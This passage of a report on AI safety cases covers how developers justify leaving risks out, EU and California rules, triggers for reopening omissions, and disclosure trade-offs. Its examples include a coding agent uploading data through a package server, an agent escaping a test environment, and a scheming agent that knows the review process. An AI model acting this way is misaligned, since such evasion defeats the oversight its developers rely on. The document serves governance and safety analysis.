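In the RobotCorp trial, the safety case's main target was less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months. The decision depended on that figure, but the team member who studied the decision recorded not understanding at all where it came from. An approver in that position can't judge whether an omission is small enough. The method requires the approver to close such a gap in understanding, rely on an expert and explain why that expert deserves trust, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide.

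The team also compared its case with British guidance on human insiders and found that the case left out the agent's possible influence over employees and the chance of the agent helping an outside attacker get in. RobotCorp had assigned misuse to a separate case, but the team thought that in a real project this might indicate a poor choice of pathways.

The team devised these exercises but didn't carry them out, so nobody yet knows how well they work. The team would also have the project group judge, by consensus, the answers to both exercises on omissions. That is a weakness, because the people who wrote the case are likely to share its blind spots.

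### What the EU and California require

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that had promised to publish safety frameworks had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but the EU and California now set some of the requirements for them.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and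 society as a whole.

The developer must set and justify criteria for accepting each risk it identifies, and allow a safety margin. It must also judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, which gives it a reason to add up small risks. In a report to the EU's AI Office, it explains why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation.

The Code therefore requires a signatory to give reasons for accepting a risk, but it requires less for leaving one out. A signatory can't omit any of the four named risks and has to describe how it looked for others. The Code doesn't clearly require a reason for each risk the signatory considered and rejected.

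Requiring developers to cover a set list of hazards may prevent more omissions than requiring them to explain what they leave out. For example, OpenAI (2026) included harmful manipulation in the framework it wrote for the EU and California, although it had dropped persuasion from its own framework.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It can now ask a developer why a risk is missing, even if the Code didn't require the developer to record the reason. But a developer that kept no record may have to reconstruct its reason afterwards, and the office would struggle to tell whether it was the real one.

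Martino Lena objects that developers still largely decide what counts as an adequate justification, and that they present their judgements as technical methods. For example, when Astra refuses a task in one of OpenAI's capability tests, OpenAI counts the refusal as a success, as if the model could have done the task. She considers this defensible, but it is a choice about which error to prefer. She wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points in a model's life where such choices arise, and to have developers account for each one. The decision to leave a risk out would naturally belong on that list.

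California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. It must also cover the internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments.

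The law defines catastrophic risk as covering only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A coding agent's accidental outage at a payments company would normally fall outside this definition, however expensive it was.

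SB 53 doesn't require developers to explain why they left a risk out of a framework. But a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it may have to explain why it stopped tracking a risk. The developer must also justify, as far as it safely can, anything it redacts from the published documents, though it can leave the same material out from the start without explanation.

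*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes the reasoning behind the law. California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, and gives public bodies ways to check what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted a similar approach. According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed companies' frameworks should be. This matters for omissions because an official can check a stated reason for leaving out a risk, but has little to check if the framework never mentions the risk. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

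### Events that should reopen an omission

The EU Code also requires a signatory to update its report after release if it has reason to think that its justification no longer holds. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, tools or use; a serious incident or near miss; and new doubts about the evaluations. A safety case can apply similar conditions to each omission.

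| Event | Example at the payments company | Omissions to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | A new model does much better at disguising faulty code | Pathways dropped because the agent could not hide a change |
| New tool or access | An engineer gives the agent a web browser | Pathways dropped because the agent had no outside connection |
| New user group | The company sells the agent to a bank | Everything excluded because only the company's own engineers used the agent |
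| Incident | A similar agent escapes from another company's test environment | Pathways dropped because the test environment was closed |
| Failed assumption | A trial shows that engineers skim a fifth of all changes | Pathways dropped because engineers read every change |

Failed assumptions can go unnoticed for years, as stress corrosion did in the pipes with leak-before-break approvals, but other events are easier to see. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one from that summer. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its earlier evaluations had missed. The model ran for longer, so it had more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach also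 led to a pause in training.

Writing the conditions for stopping a training run in advance leaves less to decide under pressure. According to Bu, OpenAI's September guidelines require any finding that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, to trigger a plan to pause all affected training runs. A run also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

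RobotCorp's case applies to a particular model version, the software around it and a set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code but can't merge it until the company has repeated its checks. One team member noticed that an agent may become more capable without any such change, as it accumulates context and becomes familiar with the code and its reviewers. A company could deal with this by also repeating some tests on a fixed schedule.

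The payments company's case on data leaks leaves out the pathway in which the agent posts customer records to a public website. Its entry for that omission might look like this:

| Entry | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Pathway left out | The agent posts customer records to a public website |
| Reason | The agent's machines cannot send data outside the company |
| Proposed by | The team that runs the agent |
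| Dissent | A security engineer showed that the agent could upload files through the package server; the team blocked uploads and she repeated her test |
| Approved by | The head of data protection, whom the engineering department cannot overrule |
| Reopens if | A test connection gets out; the agent gets a new model, tool or user group; a similar agent escapes from a closed network elsewhere |
| Until someone has reviewed it | The agent has no access to customer records |
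| Expires | After six months, even if nothing has happened |

The company needs the rule about access because a review can take weeks. Without the rule, the agent would carry on as before, and a busy team would have little reason to finish the review. The expiry date covers changes nobody noticed or thought to list.

The company also has to deal with anything that happened before it discovered the problem. RobotCorp's team pointed out that suspending an agent does nothing about code already in customers' robots, so its plan includes an audit of those products and a recall if necessary. If the payments company tests for outside connections every day, it may have to search only about a day of network records after a failed test, whereas it may have to search half a year of them if it checks only at the six-month review.

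If too many conditions can reopen an omission, reviews will become less careful. Suppose the company has 60 omissions and changes its model every month. If each change reopened all of them, the company would need 720 reviews a year, and its reviewers would soon start approving omissions without reading them. It could avoid much of this work by grouping omissions that share a reason. If 40 of the 60 depend on the closed network, one good test of the network with the new model can cover all 40.

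### The case against publishing every reason

A public list of omitted pathways could help an attacker, because it shows where the developer isn't looking. The payments company would be unwise to announce that its package server was once a way out. An AI agent might read the list too. RobotCorp's team assumed that a scheming agent would know the whole review process, and wanted the company to keep the safety case itself out of the agent's reach.

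This is a good reason to limit who reads the explanations, but the developer can still write them down. California lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if they keep the original for five years. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the detailed report, and any public version can be a summary.

If a reviewer spent one day on each of the payments company's 60 omissions, the work would take 12 weeks, and the company might prevent more harm by spending that time on better tests. It could justify most omissions in a sentence and save the longer reviews for those that could cause serious harm if the reason for them were wrong.

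Disclosure rules can also encourage developers to write less, because a court or regulator may later use a recorded doubt as evidence that the company knew about a danger. California requires developers to follow their published frameworks, which gives them another reason to promise little. Martino Lena notes that a company can satisfy the EU Code while disclosing little. A developer that explains its omissions may therefore attract more criticism than one that never mentions them.

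Regulators could reduce this problem by writing the list of risks themselves and requiring developers to address each one. They could also penalise an unrecorded omission more heavily than an honest record that turned out to be wrong. Similarly, US pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty. For safety cases, this protection would need a limit, or a developer could record a serious danger, release the model anyway and avoid a penalty.
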